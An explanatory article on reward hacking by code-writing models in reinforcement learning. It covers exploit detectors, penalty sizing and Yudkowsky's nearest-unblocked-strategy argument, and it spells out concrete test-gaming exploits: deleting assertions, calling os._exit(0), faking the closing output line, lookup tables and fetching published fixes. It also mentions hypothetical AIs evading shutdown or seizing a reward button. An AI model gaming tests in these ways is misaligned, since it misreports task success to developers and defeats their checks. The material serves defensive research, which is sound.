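# Penalties from fixed exploit detectors and the nearest unblocked strategy

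## What an exploit detector is and how its penalty acts in training

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system high reward without doing the task its designers intended. It recurs in the training of language models that write code, because the reward usually comes from automatic tests, and a program can pass a test without being correct. A developer who finds a specific way of cheating, called an exploit, can write a detector, which is a separate check that flags responses containing the exploit. Training then subtracts a penalty from the reward for those responses. The detector is fixed if it stays the same while the model keeps learning. Some researchers expect a capable model to switch to a close variant that the detector misses, while others hold that cheating stays rare when developers keep their detectors up to date and also repair the test environments.

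### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a programming problem and produces several responses. A verifier, usually a suite of tests, runs each response and returns a reward, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats with the next batch of problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, logic and coding problems, checking code with predefined test cases. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. The company used rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

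The update rule in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares responses to the same problem with one another. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

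Suppose that 4 of 16 responses pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. On a harder problem, where only one of the 16 responses passes, that response has an advantage of about +3.9. A response that tricks the tests gets the same advantage as one that solves the problem, so training reinforces exploits most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve. Every token (word fragment) in a response receives the same advantage, so if a response contains both a sound solution and an overwritten test, training reinforces both.

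### Three exploits on one task

In a small invented task, the policy must write a function `count_vowels(word)` in a file called `solution.py`. The verifier runs the file below and gives a reward of 1 if the process ends with exit code 0, which conventionally means that a program finished without error.

```python
from solution import count_vowels

assert count_vowels("banana") == 3
assert count_vowels("rhythm") == 0
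assert count_vowels("queue") == 4
print("3 tests run")
```

An honest response loops over the letters and counts the vowels. A policy with write access to the folder could more easily delete the three assertions from the test file. To catch this, the developer stores a hash of the original test file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and flags any response after which the file's hash no longer matches. The same technique protects other parts of the set-up. The safeguards in *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, include checking the grading program's hash against that of its released version.

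The policy can also put `os._exit(0)` at the top of `solution.py` without editing the test file. When the test file imports the solution, the process exits with code 0 before any assertion runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats this line as a standard reward hack, alongside objects that compare as equal to everything. An exit check catches the early exit by flagging any process that exits with code 0 without printing the closing line, "3 tests run".

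Or the function can skip the counting and look the answer up:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return {"banana": 3, "rhythm": 0, "queue": 4}[word]
```

Here the test file is intact and all three assertions run, so neither of the other rules fires. A rule that scans the syntax tree can catch this case. A parser turns the source code into a tree of its parts (function definitions, comparisons, constants, return statements), and the rule flags any function that only selects among constants by matching its argument against values from the tests.

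Each rule matches a narrow pattern. A solution that prints "3 tests run" itself and then exits passes all three checks. A close variant of a forbidden option that still scores well without triggering the rule is known as the nearest unblocked strategy. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sorted coding exploits into 54 categories, and test modification and hard-coded values make up only some of them.

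Developers therefore use broader detectors as well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined a check for edited test files with held-out tests that the policy never sees, which a lookup table will fail, and a second language model that reads and judges the response. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on the policy's activations while it writes the code. Developers can also apply fast rules first and slower review second. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, some rules, such as the one for tampering with the test runner, give a final verdict, while others, such as the one for any download from a code-hosting site, only flag the run for closer inspection.

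### Penalty, screening, block and repair

A developer can penalize a flagged response or screen it out. A penalty keeps the response in the update with a lower reward, and if that reward falls below the group's average, GRPO makes the response less likely. Screening removes the response from the update. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line work, screens out runs in which an audit has confirmed hacking. The two methods differ most in their effect when the detector misses some exploits. If it flags nine exploits in ten and training drops them, the tenth still receives its full reward and scores higher than the honest responses that failed. Screening therefore slows an exploit's growth but cannot reverse it unless the detector misses nothing. A penalty can reverse it despite some misses, because the lower rewards for the nine flagged exploits count against the full reward for the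 tenth.

A block acts earlier and prevents the action from taking effect. One kind intercepts commands before they run, as the *IQuest-Q1* set-up does with commands that try to retrieve an existing solution, but it still has to recognise those commands. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) cuts the working container off from the network, so the agent cannot fetch the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair.

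Environment repair changes the set-up so that an exploit earns nothing, without having to recognise it. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, agents edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4% of cases and read solutions from the project's version history in 4.6 to 20.5% before defences were added. The system now withholds the tests until grading, reverts any edit to a test path and hides the history while the agent works. *Maco-RL* (2026) likewise isolates and restores its protected test files. An agent can still edit these files, but its edits no longer affect the score. Repair also fixes faults that no detector on the policy could find. In 2.5% of cases the *LEGO-RL* grader applied the reference solution itself, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had done. *LEGO-RL* removed those tasks from the pool.

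A "patch" here means any penalty, block or repair that developers add in response to a known exploit. Repair is the most reliable of the three where it is available, but developers have to know about a flaw before they can fix it. Hard-coded outputs also show the limits of repair, because new tests would expose the lookup table above only if someone wrote enough of them for every task.

### Recall, false alarm rate and coverage

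Two rates describe a detector. Recall, r, is the share of actual exploits that it flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of honest responses that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 responses are exploits, a detector that flags 90 of the exploits and 45 of the 900 honest responses has r = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

False alarms make up a larger share of the penalties as training makes exploits rarer. In that batch, a third of the flagged responses are honest. If exploits drop to 10 in 1,000 and both rates hold, the detector flags 9 exploits and about 50 honest responses, so roughly 85% of the penalties apply to honest code. Some of that code will be good. For example, a lookup table is a proper way to convert month names to numbers, but the syntax-tree rule would flag it if the tests used month names.

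Published accuracy figures do not always give either rate. The best "detection rate" that Deshpande and colleagues report, 63% for GPT-5.2, is an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, so it does not give r directly.

Recall also depends on which exploits are in the sample. Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier with 15 syntax-tree features. Where the policy could edit the tests, the classifier ranked exploits above honest responses to the same problem about 99% of the time. Where the test file was read-only and the policy had to cheat inside its own solution, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Training therefore depends on the detector's coverage, which is its recall over the exploits the policy currently produces. Suppose a detector catches every edited test file and no lookup table. If nine exploits in ten are edited test files and the rest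 are lookup tables, its coverage is 0.9, but this falls to 0.1 if the proportions reverse, even with the same detector.

### The break-even penalty

How large must a penalty be? Let an exploit earn an average reward h from the verifier and the honest alternative b. Both are averages over many attempts, so b = 0.2 describes a policy that solves one problem in five. A flagged response loses P. The exploit is then worth h − rP on average, and honest work is worth b − fP, because false alarms cost it something as well. The exploit stops paying when

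h − rP < b − fP,

and if r is greater than f this rearranges to

P > (h − b) / (r − f).

For an exploit that always passes (h = 1), an honest success rate of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the threshold depends on recall as follows.

| Recall r | Break-even penalty P | Average reward of either option at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 16 | −0.60 |
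| 0.05 or less | none | – |

The size of P matters only relative to the test reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that GRPO's centring and scaling cancel any uniform rescaling of a pass-or-fail reward. By the same logic, doubling both the reward and the penalty has no effect. The required penalty also depends on how difficult the problems are for the policy. At r = 0.9, it is 0.12 for a policy that solves nine problems in ten and 1.18 for one that solves none.

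The important row of the table is the last, where r is no higher than f. There the detector flags honest work at least as often as the exploit, and a larger penalty leaves the exploit's lead unchanged or widens it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a parallel condition for the verifier. If the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones, GRPO drives the incorrect answers out, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. If it accepts incorrect answers at the higher rate, they take over. In an experiment that trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial noise in the reward, the outcome switched where the theory predicted. However, the theory assumes that all incorrect answers have the same chance of acceptance. A working exploit passes every time, even with a verifier that is strict about ordinary mistakes, so it needs its own detector.

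P also has an upper limit, well below the 16 in the table. An empty response earns 0 and, if no rule flags it, never incurs a penalty. Honest work is worth less than 0 once fP exceeds b, which here means a penalty above 4, and training then favours empty responses over honest work. A useful penalty must therefore lie between (h − b)/(r − f) and b/f, which is possible only if r/f is greater than h/b. With the numbers above, recall has to exceed 0.25. Below that, some penalties still make the exploit worth less than an empty response, but none makes honest work the best choice, so a larger penalty cannot make up for missing coverage.

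A milder penalty sets the reward of a flagged response to zero. *One to More, More to One* (2026) does this for confirmed retrieval of an outside answer when it evaluates its software agents. If the same rule were used in training, the exploit would be worth 1 − r, where r is the detector's recall, and honest work would be worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Recall would therefore have to exceed 0.81 for honest work to be worth more than the exploit.

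The averages do not show that a penalized exploit can still be reinforced. In a group of eight responses to a problem that the policy cannot solve, seven might be honest failures with a reward of 0 and one an exploit that the detector catches and penalizes by 0.5. The exploit still has the highest reward in the group, so GRPO reinforces it. A flagged exploit ranks below an honest failure only if the penalty is larger than the reward it gained.

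Jiang and colleagues observed this in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 120 steps and subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty was their monitor's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight that corresponds to P. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions on held-out problems were cheats. At weights of 2 and 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. At a weight of 1, about 30% of passes were still cheats, and at 0.5 the share was 81%, close to the level without a penalty.

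The formula fits these results fairly well. With a nearly perfect monitor and an honest success rate between 0 and 0.3, the threshold lies between 0.7 and 1. A weight of 0.5 is therefore too small, 2 is more than enough, and 1 is close enough to the threshold that learning is slow. When training continued at a weight of 1, cheating had disappeared by steps 260 to 360. The prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so the experiment is better evidence of how the size of a penalty affects cheating than of how often cheating arises unprompted.

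Their monitor also had high recall on the cheats that the policy was producing. The r in the formula applies to each exploit separately. Suppose a detector catches every edited test file but no lookup tables, and has an overall coverage of 0.9. A penalty of 0.94 would make editing the tests unprofitable, but a lookup table would still earn the full reward of 1. Honest work would earn only about 0.15, down from 0.2, because of false alarms.

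## The argument that a blocked exploit is replaced by a close variant

A penalty that catches edited test files but not lookup tables leaves the lookup table as the highest-scoring option. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend), described the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The article is about advanced AI in general, but its argument applies to any search for high scores under an incomplete set of prohibitions.

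### The penalty and the new optimum

Suppose an agent picks the option that scores highest on a criterion U. The top option, X, turns out to be harmful, so the programmers add a penalty P that they believe covers X and everything like it. The agent now maximises U − P. Whatever made X score well under U usually makes similar options score well too, so the new optimum is likely to be an option X′ that differs from X only enough to escape the penalty.

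X′ may not appear at once. If the agent cannot yet conceive of X′ or carry it out, its best available option may be one that the programmers like, so the patch seems to have worked. The problem returns when the agent becomes more capable and has more policies available to it. The programmers then need another penalty, which further gains in capability can also defeat.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 units of utility for that. The AI then plans to use cocaine, and later a new drug that is not on any list of prohibited substances. When the programmers penalize it for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then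 to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After a penalty on persuasion, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Once it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, it finds the option of altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

The quiet period before the last step matters most to anyone who judges a patch by its results. During that period the AI behaves well because it cannot reach a better-scoring option, and the programmers cannot distinguish this from the effect of a penalty that covers every exploit.

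### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects a close variant to replace a blocked exploit only under certain preconditions, one of which is that the search keeps the criterion that favored the exploit. He imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of a flaw in its evaluation. If its programmers forbid that move, the program may move the queen to the left edge because of the same flaw. Training with GRPO meets this condition, because a penalty doesn't remove the test reward that encouraged cheating.

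The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, because a programmer who wants an agent to avoid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is strategically equivalent to it. Programs are far more varied, and a programmer cannot check every piece of code that might make a test pass.

Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. People can't identify every winning move in chess, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program needs no patches to tell it which final positions count. Some coding tasks come close to this. If a function has only 256 possible inputs, a developer can test them all, and a lookup table that passes is a correct program. An early exit would still defeat those tests because the grader is also software with flaws, so the specification has to be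 complete for the grader as well as the task.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed in a comment on the entry. He thought that a system built to maximise something, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, looked doomed, and that anyone was therefore unlikely to build one. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will maximise over a rich space of options at all.

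Reinforcement learning on test results with a penalty for flagged exploits is close to the design that Christiano did not expect. The argument is weaker here, though, because GRPO only reinforces responses that the policy has sampled and does not compute the best option. A close variant that is never sampled therefore has no effect on training, however well it would score.

### Patch resistance and permitted lists

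A companion entry, *patch resistant*, uses that term for a difficulty that simple fixes tend to move elsewhere rather than remove. It traces most alleged cases to two sources. The first is that the patch blocks a step that helps with almost any goal. An AI that loses points for disabling its shutdown function can write a new function that restarts it after a shutdown, because it can still achieve more if it keeps running. The second is that a simple rule stands in for a complicated human concept. An AI that maximises smiling might pin people's lips into a smile. If its programmers redirect it to the brain states that usually produce smiles, it may propose heroin, and if they then ban artificial drugs, a genetic modification with the same effect.

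Coding exploits include both kinds. Controlling the grading process raises the score on any task, while a lookup table takes advantage of the gap between a few test cases and a correct function.

A problem with this label can still have a solution. Early AI researchers who used formal logic to reason about causes had to keep adding special cases, such as that an alarm suggests a burglar unless an earthquake set it off. Causal models such as Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities directly, made the special cases unnecessary. The equivalent in training would be a change that removes a whole family of exploits at once. For example, restoring the original test files before grading blocks every exploit that relies on editing them.

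Yudkowsky prefers to have an AI work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than allow it any strategy that isn't on a list of prohibitions. For a coding agent, a forbidden list might include the test files, the exit call and the version history. A permitted list might allow the agent to write to `solution.py`, import five named modules and return its answer through a single channel. The permitted list blocks by default the unforeseen tricks that a forbidden list would let through.

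But a list of permitted actions also blocks honest solutions that the developers didn't foresee, such as one that needs a sixth module. It still allows the lookup table, which is an ordinary function in the permitted file. To exclude the lookup table, the list would have to describe acceptable programs as well as acceptable actions, and a full description of acceptable programs is close to the complete specification that the developers lacked.

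### Five exploits, blocked one at a time

Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems honestly, so honest work averages a reward of 0.3, and five exploits each score 1.0. Each patch cuts one exploit's average reward to 0 (a penalty above the break-even level would change the ranking in the same way), and the policy always switches to the best remaining option.

| Patches | Latest patch | Best option left | Test reward | Problems solved |
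|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Edit the test file | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | Check the test file's hash | Exit before the tests run | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | Require the closing line | Print the closing line, then exit | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | Refuse forced exits | Return an object that equals everything | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4 | Check the type of the answer | Look up the expected outputs | 1.0 | 0% |
| 5 | Flag lookup tables | Work honestly | 0.3 | 30% |

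A developer who counted only the exploit just patched would see it fall to zero each time. But the share of problems solved does not change until the fifth patch, because displacement continues until honest work is the best option left.

Displacement can end even if some exploits remain unblocked. Suppose a sixth trick, which returns the same fixed answer whatever the input, passes the tests on one problem in five. Its average score of 0.2 is lower than the 0.3 from honest work. Displacement can also end when honest skill improves, since an exploit that scores 0.5 beats an honest average of 0.3 but not one of 0.6.

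However, cheating can still earn more on some problems when honest work earns more on average. If the policy solves half of its problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, honest work still averages a reward of 0.3. On the problems it never solves, honest work earns 0 and the fixed answer earns 0.2, so a policy that can tell the two groups apart will cheat on the hard half.

The order of the rows is arbitrary because all five exploits tie at 1.0. Yudkowsky refers to the option most similar to X but gives no measure of similarity, so which exploit is nearest depends on the measure chosen. Once a check protects the test file, an early exit is nearest in effort, since it takes one line of code. Editing the test runner's settings is nearest in target, because it also tampers with the grading. A lookup table might be nearest to the code that the policy already writes.

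The prediction that a close variant will replace a blocked exploit cannot be tested unless a measure of closeness is chosen in advance, because an observer could otherwise call almost any successor "close". One measure could be how often the policy already produces each exploit. The prediction that cheating will recur is easier to test, because it fails if the policy settles on honest work while an exploit that earns more reward remains within its reach.

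### Learning the general rule from the patches

Each exploit a developer patches is also an example of what the policy should not do. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked whether an AI could learn from such examples. In his illustration, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and receives a patch against breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and further patches follow for red vases, black vases and so on. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the patches as evidence and infer the general rule behind them, that it should not break vases.

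He points out that even the first patch requires some learning, since it has to cover white vases at all times, in all places and under any lighting. He hopes an AI could generalize much further, and asks whether one given patches against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it should not imprison small children. He leaves this question open, along with the worry that the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

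A commenter on the post, tristanm, saw reason for optimism because neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple functions first, and a model that memorises specific examples is usually more complex than one that generalises. A rule against breaking vases is simpler than a rule against breaking vases of certain colours, so a network should tend to learn the general rule. Tristanm was unsure whether this would still hold for systems with practically unlimited capacity.

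A later commenter objected that the reasoning works only when the rule people want is also the simpler one. If a person presses a button to give rewards, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data may be that reward comes from the button, and a system that learns this has a motive to seize the button. Armstrong agreed and added that he no longer really agreed with his old post.

Another commenter found the vase patches unrealistic. A child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other objects, and engineers who patch today's systems understand them well enough to write a fairly general fix.

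Training with a fixed detector also puts the intended rule at a disadvantage. The penalized examples fit both the general rule "do not cheat the tests" and the narrow rule "do not do what the detector flags". But an exploit that the detector misses earns the full reward of 1.0, and every such reward is evidence against the general rule. A policy that samples unflagged exploits often enough will learn the narrow rule, even if the general rule is simpler.

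Generalisation could still help at an earlier stage. If penalties for editing test files make the policy less likely to cheat in any way, it may rarely produce a lookup table, and training can only reinforce responses that occur. Whether Armstrong's proposal works for coding models depends on how much penalising one exploit reduces the frequency of the others before any of them has been rewarded.

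### The Eurisko case

Another comment on Armstrong's post cited Eurisko, a real AI program that found nearby unblocked strategies several times. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to make discoveries using heuristics, or rules of thumb. He used it to design fleets for a tournament in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Eurisko won in 1981, the organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982.

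The comment quotes part of a longer account of these designs in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983). Each fleet had to keep some ships out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one. The organisers made this exchange slower for 1982. One loophole under the new rules involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility.

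The two tactics have similar purposes, since both deal with damaged ships that would otherwise weaken the fleet. But Lenat counts the self-sinking ship among the loopholes that the new rules introduced, and he writes that the rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. Yudkowsky's argument is about variants that a patch fails to cover, whereas these patches also created new opportunities.

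The comment leaves out another replacement that Lenat describes, which was not a close variant. The 1981 fleet included a tiny, extremely agile ship that had no weapons and could not be hit. That ship was no longer legal in 1982, and a ship with massive weapons and no defence became instrumental in the new fleet. The two designs are opposites, but Eurisko reached both through the same heuristic, which recommended designs with extreme values. The organisers also outlawed fighters that could get into battle without a carrier, and Lenat names no replacement for them.

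Human players also looked for loopholes. Housman (1982) noted in a draft of the rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that many players tried to get around a limit on pilots by using robots. To deal with ships that were impossible to hit, he proposed that a natural roll of 12 always hit a fighter. In a training environment, this kind of change is called a repair. Lenat's description of the ship as illegal suggests that the final rules went further.

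Lenat credited about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, because he reviewed its results each morning, encouraged the promising ideas and weeded out mistakes (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. A week would have been too short for a new search in the first year, but the heuristics Eurisko had learned were general enough to apply to the changed game.

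Most of this is supported only by Lenat's own account. If he is right, a skilled search guided by a person found new loopholes after a round of patches, and did so faster than before. The case is much weaker evidence that the new loopholes were close to the old ones.

### What the mathematics of hackable rewards implies

A developer might hope to avoid this sequence by choosing a reward that leaves no gap to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how demanding that would be. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with the proxy, which is the reward that training uses. Writing J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π, they call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

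J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A move from π to π′ then looks like progress in training but makes the real outcome worse. In their example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

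That safe proxy exists because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Once policies can randomise freely among actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as fixed weights. If two non-constant sums of this kind rank any two policies differently, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy.

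To calculate what this means for a penalty, suppose a policy mixes honest successes, honest failures and one exploit. The true reward is 1 for an honest success and 0 otherwise. The training reward is the same, except that the exploit earns an average of x after the penalty. This ignores false alarms.

- With x = 0.5, start from 30% successes and 70% failures. A shift to 20% successes, 40% exploits and 40% failures raises the training reward from 0.30 to 0.40, while the true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.20.
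- With x = −0.5, start from 40% successes, 40% exploits and 20% failures. A shift to 30% successes and 70% failures raises the training reward from 0.20 to 0.30, while the true reward falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

Only x = 0 rules out every reversal. By this standard, a penalty is hackable whether it leaves cheating profitable or makes it clearly unprofitable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

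A developer therefore cannot expect a realistic penalty to be safe for every possible policy. The theorem does not show that training will reach a bad policy, that a new exploit will resemble the old one, or that a developer will always need another patch. In any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A language model's policies do not form a finite set, because its probabilities can vary continuously. But a network cannot represent every possible policy either, and the theory is incomplete for infinite sets restricted in this way. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the set of possible policies, which a permitted list can do, or controlling how hard training optimizes the proxy.

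A looser definition of hackability does distinguish a good penalty from a bad one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes it from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Given a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in this sense.

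If honest work is the reference policy in the five-exploit example, the training reward remains hackable through the fourth patch because the best-scoring policy solves no problems. After the fifth patch, the best-scoring policy solves 30% of the problems, so the reward is no longer hackable. Another exploit worth 1.0 that the developer had not listed would make it hackable again.

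## The argument that maintained detectors keep exploits rare

An exploit that nobody has listed does harm in training only if the policy produces it. The case for detectors rests on this fact and on the claim that developers can respond to a new exploit while it is still rare, by auditing the run as it continues, changing their rules and repairing the environments.

### Exploits the policy never samples

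The DeepSeek-R1 run sampled about 5.3 million responses. An exploit with a probability of one in 100 million per response has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that size.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether training brings such rare responses within reach. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against tests or known answers. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

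Coding models showed the same pattern, and each base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. In a separate training run on mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Judging by their probability under the base model, the trained model's responses were typical of what the base model already tended to write, although this check covered only two problems.

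Yue and colleagues studied correct solutions rather than exploits. GRPO rewards the two alike because both pass the tests, so their result is a reasonable guide to exploits as well. It suggests that training mostly makes existing exploits more frequent and leaves other possible exploits unaffected.

A developer cannot easily confirm this for a particular exploit by sampling the policy before training. If the exploit is absent from 1,000 samples, its probability is below about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). But at a probability of 0.1%, it would still appear about 5,300 times in a run of 5.3 million responses. Ruling out every exploit likely to appear once in the run would take about 16 million samples, three times as many as the run itself. An exploit's frequency also matters only when multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it, a product called exposure.

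### How far training widens the range

The probability of an exploit can also change during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data, with eight responses per problem. They tracked the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

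They argue that pass@256 declines overall because it has almost no room to rise on most training problems. If one response in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256 and only concentrates the policy on fewer solutions. The overall figure can therefore fall even when the model gains new capabilities.

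When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems on which all eight responses had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. With no successful responses to reinforce, such updates can only make the failed responses less likely, which shifts probability to other responses. A penalty on a flagged exploit shifts probability in the same way, and some of it may go to exploits that the policy had rarely tried.

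Training on honest tasks can make longer exploits feasible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new abilities in RLVR to improvement in existing ones. In its account, the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, so improving the individual steps opens up solutions that were previously inaccessible. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time, so the whole chain works once in 100,000 attempts. If training on honest tasks raises each step to 50%, the chain works about 3% of the time, even though no one rewarded the exploit.

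Researchers have partly reconciled these findings. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training improves selection where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. It also reports the ProRL project's objection that earlier experiments covered narrow domains and stopped too soon for real exploration. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the results of Yue and of ProRL as cases of one conditional theorem, in which the base model must overtake the trained one only for some distributions of problem difficulty.

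Coding agents may be less constrained than the models in the original study. Yue and colleagues suggest that one possible reason training added nothing new is that the models did not interact repeatedly with an environment. An agent that can list files, run commands and read error messages may find an exploit that it would never have written in a single response.

A model can also learn new exploits by imitation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, does extend what the trained model can solve, but those responses may include exploits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 passing transcripts from the data used to fine-tune a coding agent, all with patches that differed from the reference solution. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the patches to be incorrect even though they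 passed the tests. One of these patches checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a hard-coded table.

Limited sampling is thus a good reason to expect that most conceivable exploits won't appear in a short run on familiar problems. This reason is weaker for long runs with agents, where the case for detectors depends more on maintaining them.

### Catching an exploit while it is still rare

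Suppose a new exploit makes up 0.1% of responses and its share doubles every 20 steps. Auditors read 500 random responses at the start and again every 20 steps. The first audit has a 39% chance of including the exploit, the second 63% and the third 86%. All three miss it only about 3% of the time, and its share at the third audit is still 0.4%. The developers can then add a rule for it, with a penalty above the break-even level, long before it dominates training.

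The calculation assumes that auditors recognise the exploit when they see it and that it spreads slowly enough for them to act. GRPO doesn't guarantee slow growth, because it gives rare passing responses on hard problems an especially large advantage.

Several defences can stop more exploits than one can. If two detectors each miss 20% of exploits and their errors are independent, 4% get past both. If they miss the same exploits, 20% get past both. Adding a second language model with the same instructions as the first may therefore help little, whereas removing leaked solutions from the environment prevents copying even when no detector would recognise it.

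### The defences around MiMo-V2.6

The Chinese company Xiaomi combined all of these measures when it trained its two MiMo-V2.6 models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. In early experiments, the policy had tended to cheat. In repository-repair tasks, for example, it looked for the published fix instead of working out its own. Once, while repairing the Python testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and read the corrected source.

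Xiaomi first addressed the model's habits by turning the early cases into training examples for mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises the relevant turn and continues from the task description. The revised reasoning leaves the original error recognisable and makes the correction explicit. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that these examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

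Xiaomi then cleaned the environments. Building a project with its fix already applied can leave traces of the solution, so the company removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and any caches that might contain the answer, including those outside the repository. It also deleted all version history after each task's starting point. It isolated the environments from the network so that the policy couldn't reach the published fixes, and explicitly instructed the policy not to retrieve existing solutions.

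Xiaomi then used a hack agent, a model that searched the prepared environments for exploits. Xiaomi gave it the known exploits as examples, and it found many new ones that had not appeared in training and that the cleanup did not cover. Xiaomi closed these and repeated the search, finding further weaknesses over several rounds, until the hack agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

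The empty final round reflects only what that searcher could find, and other searchers may find more. Rajan asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 software-repair tasks. He counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs. Together the runs covered 35 different tasks, so a typical run missed about a fifth of them. However, both models saw part of the reference solution, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 hacked about 16 tasks per run.

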